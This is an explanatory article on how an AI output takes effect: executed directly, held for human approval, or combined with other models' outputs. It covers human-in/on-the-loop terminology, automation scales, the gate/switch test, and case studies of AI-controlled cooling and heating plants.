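# What happens to an AI system's output: direct execution, human approval, or combination with other AI outputs

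## The path from an AI output to its effect

A trained AI model takes in data and produces a result, such as a number, a label, a text or a command. Computer scientists call this step inference, and the result is an *inference output*. The output alone changes nothing outside the computer. Software may carry it out at once, a person may have to approve it first, or the action may depend on it together with other AI systems' outputs on the same question. An output's *role* is what must still happen before it affects the world. The role affects whether anyone can catch a mistake before it does harm.

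The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what software the EU's AI Act covers, sort outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones, as when a model estimates electricity use from smart-meter readings and weather forecasts. A recommendation suggests an action. A decision is an outcome that the system brings about without human intervention. Whether an output is a recommendation or a decision depends on what happens after the model produces it. A recruitment system's suggestions of whom to hire are recommendations as long as people evaluate them, but they "become decisions" if software applies them automatically.

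### The control loop

An output that concerns equipment usually enters a *control loop*, which is a repeated cycle of measuring a system, choosing an action, carrying it out and measuring the result. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature, switches the heating on or off and reads the temperature again. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the usual hardware. Sensors send measurements to a controller, which uses the *set-point*, or target value, to work out a response and sends it to actuators such as valves, switches and motors. If an open door or sunshine then changes the temperature, the sensors detect the change and the cycle repeats.

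*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop more loosely, as sensing, decision-making and intervention, so that it also covers companies and governments. Under this definition, a group of people and tools can make decisions jointly, so an AI model may do all of the decision-making or only part of it. The paper also points out that a loop has to run fast enough for its surroundings. For example, a heating system that measures the room's temperature once a year is unlikely to keep it comfortable, however strong the heater.

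Large buildings use layered control loops. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) describes the usual split for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC): a supervisory level picks set-points at intervals of minutes to hours, and local feedback loops hold the equipment to them. Each chiller, the machine that cools water for the air conditioning, has its own set-point for the water temperature. In most plants, these set-points come from fixed rules that engineers have programmed from experience and basic physics, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes replacing the rules with a trained model. The model would output only the set-points, and ordinary controllers would adjust the equipment to meet them.

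### One number in three buildings

Suppose three office buildings use the same trained model to run their cooling. In each building, a chiller cools water, pumps send it through coils, and fans blow air across the coils into the rooms. The model takes the weather, the time and the cooling load as inputs, and one afternoon it outputs a setting of 7 °C for the chilled water.

The 7 °C set-point is a compromise between chiller efficiency and pump power. Zhao and colleagues simulated a similar plant for an office in Brisbane, comparing a controller that could choose any set-point from 5.5 to 11 °C with a fixed setting of 6.67 °C. Each extra degree made the chiller about 3% more efficient, but the coil then needed more water to do the same cooling, and pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow. The best set-point was about 7.75 °C under a light load and about 5.6 °C under a heavy one,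 so 7 °C suits a load somewhere in between. The trained controller used only 0.18% less energy than the fixed setting. Above about 8 °C, however, the pump reached full speed and the plant could no longer keep the supply air cool enough, so people in the building would feel the effect of an erroneous output of 11 °C.

In one of the buildings, the AI's output of 7 °C goes straight to the chiller's controller, which begins to act on it without anyone's approval. The output is an *executed decision*, meaning that it takes effect without any person's contribution.

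In another setup, the same number appears on a building engineer's screen as a *proposal*, and the chiller keeps its old set-point until the engineer approves the new one.

The remaining building has two more models, one that forecasts how much cooling the building will need over the next few hours and one that forecasts the price of electricity. A program combines all three outputs to set the temperature it sends to the chiller. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, electricity cost 0.08 Australian dollars per kilowatt-hour from 11:00 to 16:00 and 0.48 from 16:00 to 21:00, which makes it worth cooling the fabric of the building early and letting it warm up slowly through the evening. If the evening will be hot and expensive, the program might send 6 °C instead of 7. This is a *joint AI decision*, meaning that it depends on the outputs of two or more AI systems, and the temperature sent to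 the chiller may be one that none of the models produced.

The same model produces the same output in all three buildings, so examining the model alone would not reveal which building it was running in. The model's role depends on how its output is connected to the equipment, and an engineer may be able to change that connection by editing a line of configuration, leaving the model as it is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. It rates what an agent is technically able to do separately from the autonomy its owner allows, and the ability rating informs the owner's decision but does not determine it.

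### What changes with the connection

Rerouting the number changes who can stop an error, how long they have, what they see and who answers for the result.

| Path of the 7 °C | Who can stop an error | Time available | What they see | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the controller (executed decision) | An automatic limit beforehand, if there is one; afterwards, anyone watching the plant | None for a person before the controller acts; after that, however long the rooms take to warm up | Water and room temperatures, alarms, complaints | The building's operator, who made the connection, and the model's developer |
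| To the engineer's screen (proposal) | The engineer | As long as the old set-point will do | The proposed number and whatever readings the screen shows beside it | The operator and developer, and also the engineer who approved |
| Into a program with two forecasts (joint AI decision) | The program, if the outputs conflict and its rules allow for that | The moment of weighing, unless a person reviews the result | The final number, and the separate outputs if the software logs them | The operator and possibly several developers, with the fault hard to locate |

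How much time is enough depends on the equipment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a second control loop around the one that does the work, in which the overseer monitors, weighs the risks, and then decides whether to intervene. This outer loop can also be too slow, like the once-a-year thermostat. If the model picks a new set-point every hour and the engineer reads the log each morning, the engineer can change today's settings, but it is too late to change last night's.

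*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, regardless of who authorises it. An engineer in any of the three buildings can put the set-point back in a few seconds, but no one can take back a sent email, even if a manager approved it first.

Responsibility is harder to assign. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) borrows the terms *provider* and *deployer* from the EU's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and brings it to market or into service, while a deployer uses it under its own authority. Each of the three buildings has both. An approval step adds a named person, who may have had ten seconds and a single number on which to base the decision. Combining models can add more providers, and if 6 °C is wrong, the fault may lie in one of the forecasts or in the way the program weighed them.

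### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature describes the person's position instead of the output's role, and it uses three phrases:

- *Human in the loop*: no action takes effect until a person approves it.
- *Human on the loop*: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- *Human out of the loop*: the system acts by itself and no person is in a position to stop individual actions.

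Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, match these positions to the pace of the work. Human approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person has time to learn the state of the craft and evaluate the recommendation. Human monitoring suits work that is too fast for a person to approve every step. Hobbs and Li reserve the out-of-the-loop position for cases such as a craft that cannot communicate regularly with its operator.

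Authors do not use the phrases consistently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the person in the loop prevents unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person provides responses used for further training. Baum and Laux criticise computer scientists for applying the phrase both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The annotator takes no part in individual hiring decisions, and the manager may never look at one. They propose asking whether the decision could go ahead without the person.

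The phrases don't match the roles exactly either. A proposal always puts a human in the loop. An executed decision may have a human on the loop, if someone is watching and has a working way to intervene, or no human at all. An action that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it within a set time falls between the two. A joint AI decision can fit any of these positions, since the program that weighs the outputs can send its result to the chiller or to the engineer's screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds another position, "over the loop", for a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It rates approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping as the volume of decisions grows.

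### Supervisory control

Industry used an arrangement similar to the chilled-water one half a century ago. Nimmo dates the start of computer control to the early 1970s in *What is a supervisory system?*. The computers had little memory and few outputs, but they could change the set-points of the existing electronic controllers. In continuous polymer production, for example, operators had adjusted those set-points by hand during start-up and had often overcompensated, which disturbed the process again. The early computers took over that adjustment and left the rest of the control equipment unchanged.

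Engineers call this supervisory control, a term that also covers a person supervising a partly autonomous machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) helped make the division of work between operator and computer a subject of study in its own right. The report, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and robot arms from a distance. Undersea work suited this question because divers were reaching the limits of depth, remote-controlled arms were clumsy, and nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot for the work. The remaining option was a machine that could do short stretches of a job alone while a person gave orders, watched and stepped in. One MIT system of the time let an operator program an arm to take a nut off a bolt, start the routine with one button, and take back control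 by pulling on the control stick.

The two researchers also devised a ten-level scale of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading machines by autonomy to this scale. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases and places such work in the last. Researchers first worked on displays and controls, then modeled the entire loop, including the operator, and then turned to computers that aid the operator's decisions or implement them. The distinction between aiding and implementing is close to the current one between AI outputs that propose a decision and those that are executed.

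### Several roles in one system

One system can have several roles, one for each kind of action. Baum and Laux give the example of an automated car. It changes lanes only after the driver confirms. It chooses a route around traffic by default, though the driver can override the choice. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand, if the car allows that.

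Industrial plants show the same mixture. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries, describes AI uses at each level of a plant. Close to the machinery, a controller may run a small trained model that balances loads or keeps a process in a known safe state. One level up, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators, who decide on any repair. Site-wide systems may make recommendations to help operators decide what to do. The models at all these levels are mostly predictive machine learning models, and they differ in where their outputs go.

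According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), an AI agent's autonomy is an adjustable parameter of the software around the model, and an organisation can set it separately for each task and tool. An agent may run freely under normal conditions but stop for approval before it performs an irreversible operation or handles sensitive data. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes designs in which users choose, before the agent starts, the conditions under which it must ask for approval. Similarly, the owner of a cooling plant could let the model change the set-point by up to a degree, require the engineer's approval for larger changes, and prevent the model from shutting down a chiller.

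## How to tell which role an output has

A buyer who hears that an AI system has a "human in the loop" still doesn't know whether the system waits for that person. Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines on a ten-level scale since the 1970s. Baum and Laux propose a simpler test, which is to ask what happens when the person does nothing.

### Ten levels and four functions

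Sheridan and Verplank's scale, devised for undersea work, runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person. Sheridan's book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column is not part of the scale.

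| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts when the time runs out |
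| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The computer acts |

These levels mostly concern choosing and acting, but a machine can also help with the work before a choice. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore distinguish four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own degree of automation, which a single grade for the whole system would not show. In the building where an engineer approves the chilled-water setting, sensors gather the temperatures and the model analyses them without anyone's help. The model also picks 7 °C, but the choice takes effect only if the engineer agrees, which is level 5.

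Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. Sheridan replies in his book that the scale in the original report was never intended to.

Newer scales for AI agents have a similar limitation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the user's part: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent does routine work alone and stops for approval before consequential actions, so a single level includes both executed decisions and proposals. The paper leaves open how an agent would recognise a consequential action that the user had not specified. An agent that failed to recognise one would carry it out without approval.

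### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux's objection to the ten levels concerns the step from 5 to 6, which is one of nine steps on the scale. At both levels the computer shows the person a suggestion that they can refuse. But if the engineer is in a meeting and misses the suggestion, the level 5 system does nothing, while the level 6 system changes the chiller's set-point.

They define the two positions by cause and effect:

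- A person is a *gate* if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution.
- A person is a *switch* if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override them, or to stop the process itself.

They use "default" to mean the path the process follows when nobody outside it intervenes. They use "human in the loop" only for the gate and "human on the loop" only for the switch.

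The definitions describe how a process normally works rather than what happens on one occasion. If an engineer overrides one set-point in a system that normally runs by itself, that day's temperature depends on the engineer. The engineer is still a switch, though, because tomorrow's set-point will take effect without anyone's involvement. An engineer who watches all day and changes nothing has no causal effect on the set-points, but Baum and Laux don't regard such watching as idle, since the engineer would have stopped a bad output.

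### Two questions to ask

The test becomes a procedure once the user has picked out one kind of action.

1. What happens if nobody responds? If the action waits, the person is a gate and the output is a proposal.
2. If the action goes ahead anyway, can a person step in before it takes effect? If so, there is a veto window. If not, the output is an executed decision, even if someone reviews it later.

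Suppose the engineer's screen shows "Approve 7 °C?" above a fifteen-minute countdown. If the request expires at zero and the chiller keeps its old setting, the output needs human approval. If the new setting takes effect at zero, the output is executed directly unless the engineer intervenes. The screen could look the same in both cases, so finding out requires reading the configuration or letting the countdown run out in a test.

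The second question is about the order of events, so a long delay doesn't matter in itself. A clerk who checks a batch of letters twelve hours after the software wrote them is still in time if the letters don't go out until the next morning. Baum and Laux give a similar example, in which an organisation releases decisions only after batch review. They class the reviewer as a switch, which seems right only if the batch would also go out unreviewed. If the release has to wait for the reviewer, the reviewer is a gate by their own definition.

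Applied to their automated car, the two questions give a different result for each action:

| Action | If the driver does nothing | Can the driver step in before it takes effect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | The car stays in its lane | Not needed; the car waits | Gate: the output is a proposal |
| Reroute around traffic | The car takes the new route | Yes, until the car turns off | Switch: the car acts unless stopped |
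| Brake in an emergency | The car brakes | No, it happens too fast | Executed decision |

Baum and Laux call it anticipatory involvement when the driver has adjusted the braking beforehand. To separate this from ordinary design work, they require that the person can see how the system behaves in use and revise the setting. A threshold that the manufacturer fixes for the life of the car doesn't qualify.

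*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes a comparable check for hospitals to make before they buy a system. A patient or clinician should be able to have a person review any diagnostic agent's output before anyone acts on it clinically. An agent that doesn't allow this fails the check, however well it performs. The review happens only on request, so the output may be used without one. Patients who don't know that an AI system made the diagnosis are unlikely to request a review.

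Neither question reveals a joint AI decision. To find one, a user has to check whether the software between the model and the action lets another AI system's output change what happens. If it does, the two questions apply to the combined result.

### Usage levels in safety engineering

Safety engineers classify *safety functions* in a way that looks similar but measures something else. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. One example in a cooling plant is a cut-out that stops a chiller when the refrigerant pressure gets too high.

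The classification comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report by two international standards bodies, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. The text presents these usage levels as an example of a scheme:

- *A1*: the AI is used in a safety-related system, and "automated decision-making of the system function using AI technology is possible".
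- *A2*: the AI is used in such a system, but no automated decision-making is possible. The example is AI that performs diagnostics within the system.
- *B1 and B2*: engineers use the AI only while they develop the system. B1 applies if the resulting function can make automated decisions, and B2 if it cannot.
- *C*: the AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety system has to act.
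- *D*: the AI has no effect on the safety function, because designers have separated the two sufficiently and controlled the AI's behaviour.

The distinction between A1 and A2 resembles the one between acting and advising, but the definitions don't mention a person. An AI safety function that acts unless someone vetoes it clearly belongs in A1, because automated decision-making is possible. The definitions don't make clear how to classify an AI system that proposes a safety action for a person to approve.

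The usage level is also a poor guide to an output's role outside the safety function. Suppose a cooling model sends its set-points straight to the chiller, which executes them. The model's usage level would still be only C if the set-points made the pressure cut-out trip more or less often, or D if its designers had ruled out any effect on the cut-out.

The level affects how much evidence engineers need. TR 5469 combines it with a second grade for how far known methods can show that the AI technology has the required safety properties. For technology that no known method can cover, the report had no adequate set of requirements at levels A1 to C. At level D, engineers can apply the risk-reduction concepts of existing safety standards to any AI technology. Level D is also the only level where the example table allows a model to keep learning in service.

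A separate clause covers supervision, which may be done by a technical control function or a person "whose task it is to intervene in critical situations or to acknowledge system decisions", a description that covers both switches and gates. According to the clause, a person can add risk, for example when a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an autonomous car because the car seems to be driving too carefully. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with the same title. The comment period on a draft of its part on applications closed in April 2026.

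### Three hard cases

Suppose a manager must sign off every refund that an AI system drafts, and has signed the last ten thousand without reading them. The manager is still a gate, because the refunds would stop if nobody could sign. Baum and Laux say explicitly that a mandatory sign-off counts "however routine" it is. They also say that a person who approves without judgment is not an overseer, because an overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. On their account, a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a careless gate, and people who approve large volumes do often become careless. The classification changes only if the approval stops depending on a person. If the manager writes a script that clicks "approve", the refunds become executed decisions, even though the form still has a space for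 a signature.

A score that everyone follows is harder to classify. A judge may receive a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The judge decides the sentence, so the score's role is to inform a human approval step, but it can still shape the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the score.

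Baum and Laux handle this with a second distinction, between a person who could in principle reach the same judgment independently and one whose judgment depends on how the machine represents the case. They put a judge with a risk score in the independent group and a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display in the dependent group. They add that the difference is a matter of degree. A judge who never departs from the score may be closer to the surgeon than their example suggests. An organisation could check how often its staff depart from the score, and whether they depart from it when it is wrong.

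An output's role also depends on which process one examines. If software produces a credit score automatically and a bank employee makes the final decision on the loan, the lending requires human approval but the scoring does not. If the bank's software rejects everyone below a cut-off before the employee sees the file, the score directly determines the outcome for those applicants and serves as advice for the rest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case on the separate question of whether a score counts in law as a decision.

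The definitions have a gap when the machine may overrule a human adviser. If the system proceeds whether or not the adviser replies, and the adviser can't stop it, the adviser is only a source of data, not a gate or a switch. But suppose the system waits for the adviser's opinion and then does whatever it calculates to be best. Under Baum and Laux's definition, the adviser is a gate because no decision comes out without the contribution, even though the adviser can't stop a decision by objecting. The procedure therefore needs one more question for such cases: if the person refuses, must the system comply? *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes this a condition of meaningful human control. If a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must provide a way to change it and must use the revised result.

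In some systems, the role of the AI's output varies from case to case. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes systems that treat the AI as a peer of the human decision-maker and combine their decisions by a rule, such as adopting the one made with higher confidence. Under that rule, a person's refusal holds only when the person is more confident than the AI.

### When the AI assists and the person decides

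Both positions in the causal test describe people in relation to an AI-driven process. But in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue that many systems labeled "human in the loop" are the reverse, with AI assisting a process that people drive. They call this "AI in the loop". They compare a video recommender, which takes corrections from people but decides what to show, with a program that assists a physician. The physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and the program suggests reconsidering because the patient has diabetes. The physician may answer that the acute pain matters more, or may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. Either way, the physician decides, and could treat the patient without the program.

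What a system is called affects how developers evaluate it. Accuracy on a test set is a fair measure of a recommender that makes its own choices. A clinical assistant might be accurate and still leave patients no better off, so its developers need to measure health outcomes and remove parts of the system to see what each contributes. The sources of error also differ. A system that decides with human input has to guard against bad advice from people, while one that assists a person can also fail because the person misreads its output.

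*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents and adds a difference in how often people take part. They take part continuously when AI assists them, but only at certain points when an agent does the work, usually because of risk, uncertainty or a policy.

The objection does show a limit of the causal test. The physician who writes a prescription and the manager who signs refunds unread are both gates, although the physician does most of the thinking and the manager does none. To separate them, we can also ask what would happen without the AI. The physician would go on prescribing, while the manager would have no refunds to sign until someone drafted them. This second question supplements the original test but cannot replace it. For example, Natarajan and colleagues list fraud detection as a task to automate,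 with AI flagging transactions and people confirming them. If the bank blocks no payment until a person confirms, that person is still a gate, even though the AI drives the process.

*Metis AI* (2026) goes further and recommends a "human in the lead" for tasks that call for judgment, relationships and accountability. The person performs the task, and the AI supplies analysis and drafts. The paper calls this involvement "constitutive" and approval of an AI recommendation merely "supervisory". Baum and Laux also use "constitutive", but for any contribution the process cannot do without, including a click on "approve", which *Metis AI* would call supervisory.

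### What the loop metaphor hides

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, want people to use the word "loop" much more sparingly. They modelled the title on "greenwashing" and use it for language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without explaining what the human does.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase "in the loop" mixes up two meanings. Someone kept in the loop at work receives information and usually doesn't have to act on it, while a control loop carries commands as well as information. The phrase can easily make a person who only receives information sound like they are in control. They accept the term for remotely supervised robots and for machine learning that improves through repeated human feedback. They reject it for most deployed decision systems, where information arrives from many places and the outcome doesn't routinely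 return to the system.

This criticism also applies to some of the proposed replacements. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman preferred to put computers in the loop and people at the centre. Wilson and colleagues reply that this keeps the misleading image and still reduces many arrangements to points on a single scale. They do find Natarajan and colleagues' underlying distinction useful, because it separates help a machine gives a person from help a person gives a machine.

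Baum and Laux can accept much of this. They also think the spatial metaphor of a loop obscures more than it reveals, and although they keep the familiar phrases, their definitions don't rely on it. The test works as well on a loan application, which involves no loop, as on a chiller. It can also expose some exaggerated claims. If a company advertises human review but its software sends out rejections after 24 hours whether or not anyone has looked, the reviewer can at most stop a rejection that would otherwise go out without approval.

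The causal account helps less with a gate that exists but does nothing useful. Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it, and they suspect humanwashing where no effect is evident. Who acts by default is only one of many features they would examine, along with when the person can intervene and how far the person's information overlaps with the machine's. Information is a particular problem with a switch, because the person has to notice a problem without being asked for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that such monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. In the cooling plant, an alarm for any set-point outside last month's range might go off at a sensible 5.6 °C on the hottest day of the year and stay silent at a wasteful 7 °C.

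## Outputs that are carried out directly

When an AI system sets a chiller's temperature without anyone's approval, its output still passes through several pieces of software and hardware before the water gets any colder. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes the whole chain for a system that Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane ran in two live facilities. Every five minutes, the system went through these steps:

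1. *Sensor snapshot.* The building's management system collects about fifty readings, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on.
2. *Inference.* Neural networks take up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings and predict, for each one, how much energy the plant would use over the next 15 minutes and whether it would stay within its limits.
3. *Choice of action.* A program discards the combinations that would probably break a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
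4. *Transmission.* The program sends the chosen settings to the building.
5. *Local check.* The building's management system checks that the settings are safe and may change them.
6. *Actuators.* Ordinary controllers adjust valves, pumps and compressors until the plant reaches the settings.
7. *New measurement.* The next snapshot shows the result, and the cycle starts again.

Only the second step uses a trained model, and the model produces only predictions. Ordinary code has about a minute to turn them into a command, because the readings must still be current when the plant carries out the command.

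### Set-points and actuators

An AI system can change a set-point or move equipment itself, for instance by positioning a valve. If the AI system crashes or loses its connection, a chiller keeps holding its set-point temperature, but a valve that depends on direct AI commands stays where the last command left it, even as the load and the weather change.

A set-point doesn't protect against a bad target, though. If the target is mistakenly set to 11 °C instead of a sensible 7 °C, the controller will bring the water to 11 °C just as reliably.

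Many systems mix the two. At one of the Trane facilities, the AI system had twelve outputs. Seven were set-points for temperature, flow or pressure, and the other five were the numbers of chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run. To protect the chillers, the building's managers allowed them to switch on or off only once every two hours, so a model choosing how many to run would have had to predict cooling needs two hours ahead. The researchers used fixed rules for that choice instead.

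### Google's data centres: first advice, then control

Google has used AI in data centre cooling both to recommend actions and to control the equipment directly. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the version that made recommendations. Its neural networks were trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the site's future energy efficiency. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could simulate a recommendation and check that it would keep the site within its operating limits. Operators then vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand.

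*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators themselves pushed to remove the approval step. The system's recommendations had taught them some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether the system could save as much energy without their having to do so.

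In the 2018 version, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the combination that should use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then carries out those actions.

Instructions go through two sets of checks before they reach the equipment. In the cloud, the software estimates its confidence in each possible action, drops the low-confidence ones, and compares the rest with a list of constraints that the operators wrote. On site, the local control system checks the incoming instructions against its own constraints, so it can still stop a bad instruction if the cloud software is faulty.

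These checks are among eight safeguards, which also include continuous monitoring, a smooth automatic switch to a neutral state if the system breaks a constraint, and conventional rules that can take over. Operators can also leave AI control at any time. They still supervise the plant but no longer choose each setting.

When the system took over direct control, Google also gave it a narrower operating range and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was struck that even within those limits the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

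### What the savings figures measure

The reported savings differ in what they measure as well as in the role of the output.

| Reported saving | Role | What fell | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Evans and Gao) | Recommendation | Energy used for cooling | A live data centre without the system's recommendations |
| 15% (Evans and Gao) | Recommendation | All energy overhead beyond what the computers use | The same |
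| 12%, rising to about 30% (Gamble and Gao) | Direct control | Energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| 9% and 13% (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems*) | Direct control | Energy used by the chiller plant | Fixed rules on alternate days |

The 40% and the 15% describe the same improvement. Data-centre operators measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. The overhead is everything above 1. Google reports a fleet-wide average of 1.09 for 2025, or 9 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing. At a site with that ratio, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the PUE to about 1.077 and cut total electricity use by a little over 1%.

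The 30% figure comes from the first nine months of direct control. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12% to the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. A comparison with a site's own past can also pick up changes in weather or equipment, so the added data may not account for the whole rise.

The 40% and 30% figures have different units and baselines, and neither post compares the two roles at the same site, so the figures don't show that the operators' approval accounts for the ten-point difference. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions more broadly that such figures are not always comparable and may be of little use to other operators in estimating their own savings. The 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

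### Was it reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring rewards by trying them. In predictive control, a program forecasts the results of possible actions, carries out the best one and then forecasts again. Neither of Google's two posts calls its system reinforcement learning, but ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* described the 2018 system as learning by trial and error. Irpan (2018), a Google researcher sceptical of deep reinforcement learning, had already counted the company's data-centre work as one of only two practical uses of it that he could find.

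Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count Google's data centre cooling controller as reinforcement learning until a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. The best evidence for the label is the paper on the Trane trials, which has DeepMind and Google authors and calls its own reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one that cooled Google's data centres. That makes the label plausible, although "similar" leaves room for doubt. The boundary between reinforcement learning and predictive control is also blurry. Lazic, Lu and colleagues describe a separate Google system as an application of reinforcement learning in a paper titled *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*.

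The label "reinforcement learning" matters to the people in the building mainly because such a program may experiment, and when its outputs go straight to the equipment, it experiments on the equipment that serves them. In the Trane trials, the program chose an uncertain but promising action 5% of the time to learn from it.

### Trials in two commercial facilities

The Trane trials had a stronger design than either of Google's reports. One site was a university plant that cooled several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For about three months at each site, the AI system and Trane's fixed rules ran the cooling plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less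 at the other, and it kept within the comfort limits about as often as the rules did.

The researchers think an average plant might save more, because Trane had tuned its rules before the trials. But the trials ran in a season of changing weather, and the system did best when the weather was cool and the load was low. On hot days the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves little to optimise, so a plant in a hot climate might save less. Part of the gain came from running the cooling towers harder, which gave the chillers colder water to reject heat into and reduced the plant's total power use.

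Writing down the limits took a lot of work. The system had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Software can guarantee that a setting stays in range, but it can only predict a later temperature. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never needed to list them all in advance. Some of their constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action, in which case control went back to the fixed rules. Others prohibited settings that the fixed rules were using without trouble.

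In the historical data, the old rules had kept many settings constant, so the neural networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the settings. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing a setting. The researchers discovered this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as an engineer would expect. They fixed it by selecting the inputs more carefully and training only on data from periods of AI control, even though they had about ten times as much data from periods of rule-based control.

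### A factory's heating network

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more recent trial that went less well. A controller ran the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Every three minutes, it chose the operating state of a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. Local controllers still handled the pumps and valves, and the old rules took over temporarily if a storage tank got too hot or too cold.

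The controller had learned in a simulation, where it beat the rules on most measures. In the factory, it lost to them on most.

| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation: AI | Factory, 3 days: rules | Factory: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
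| Average run of the heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

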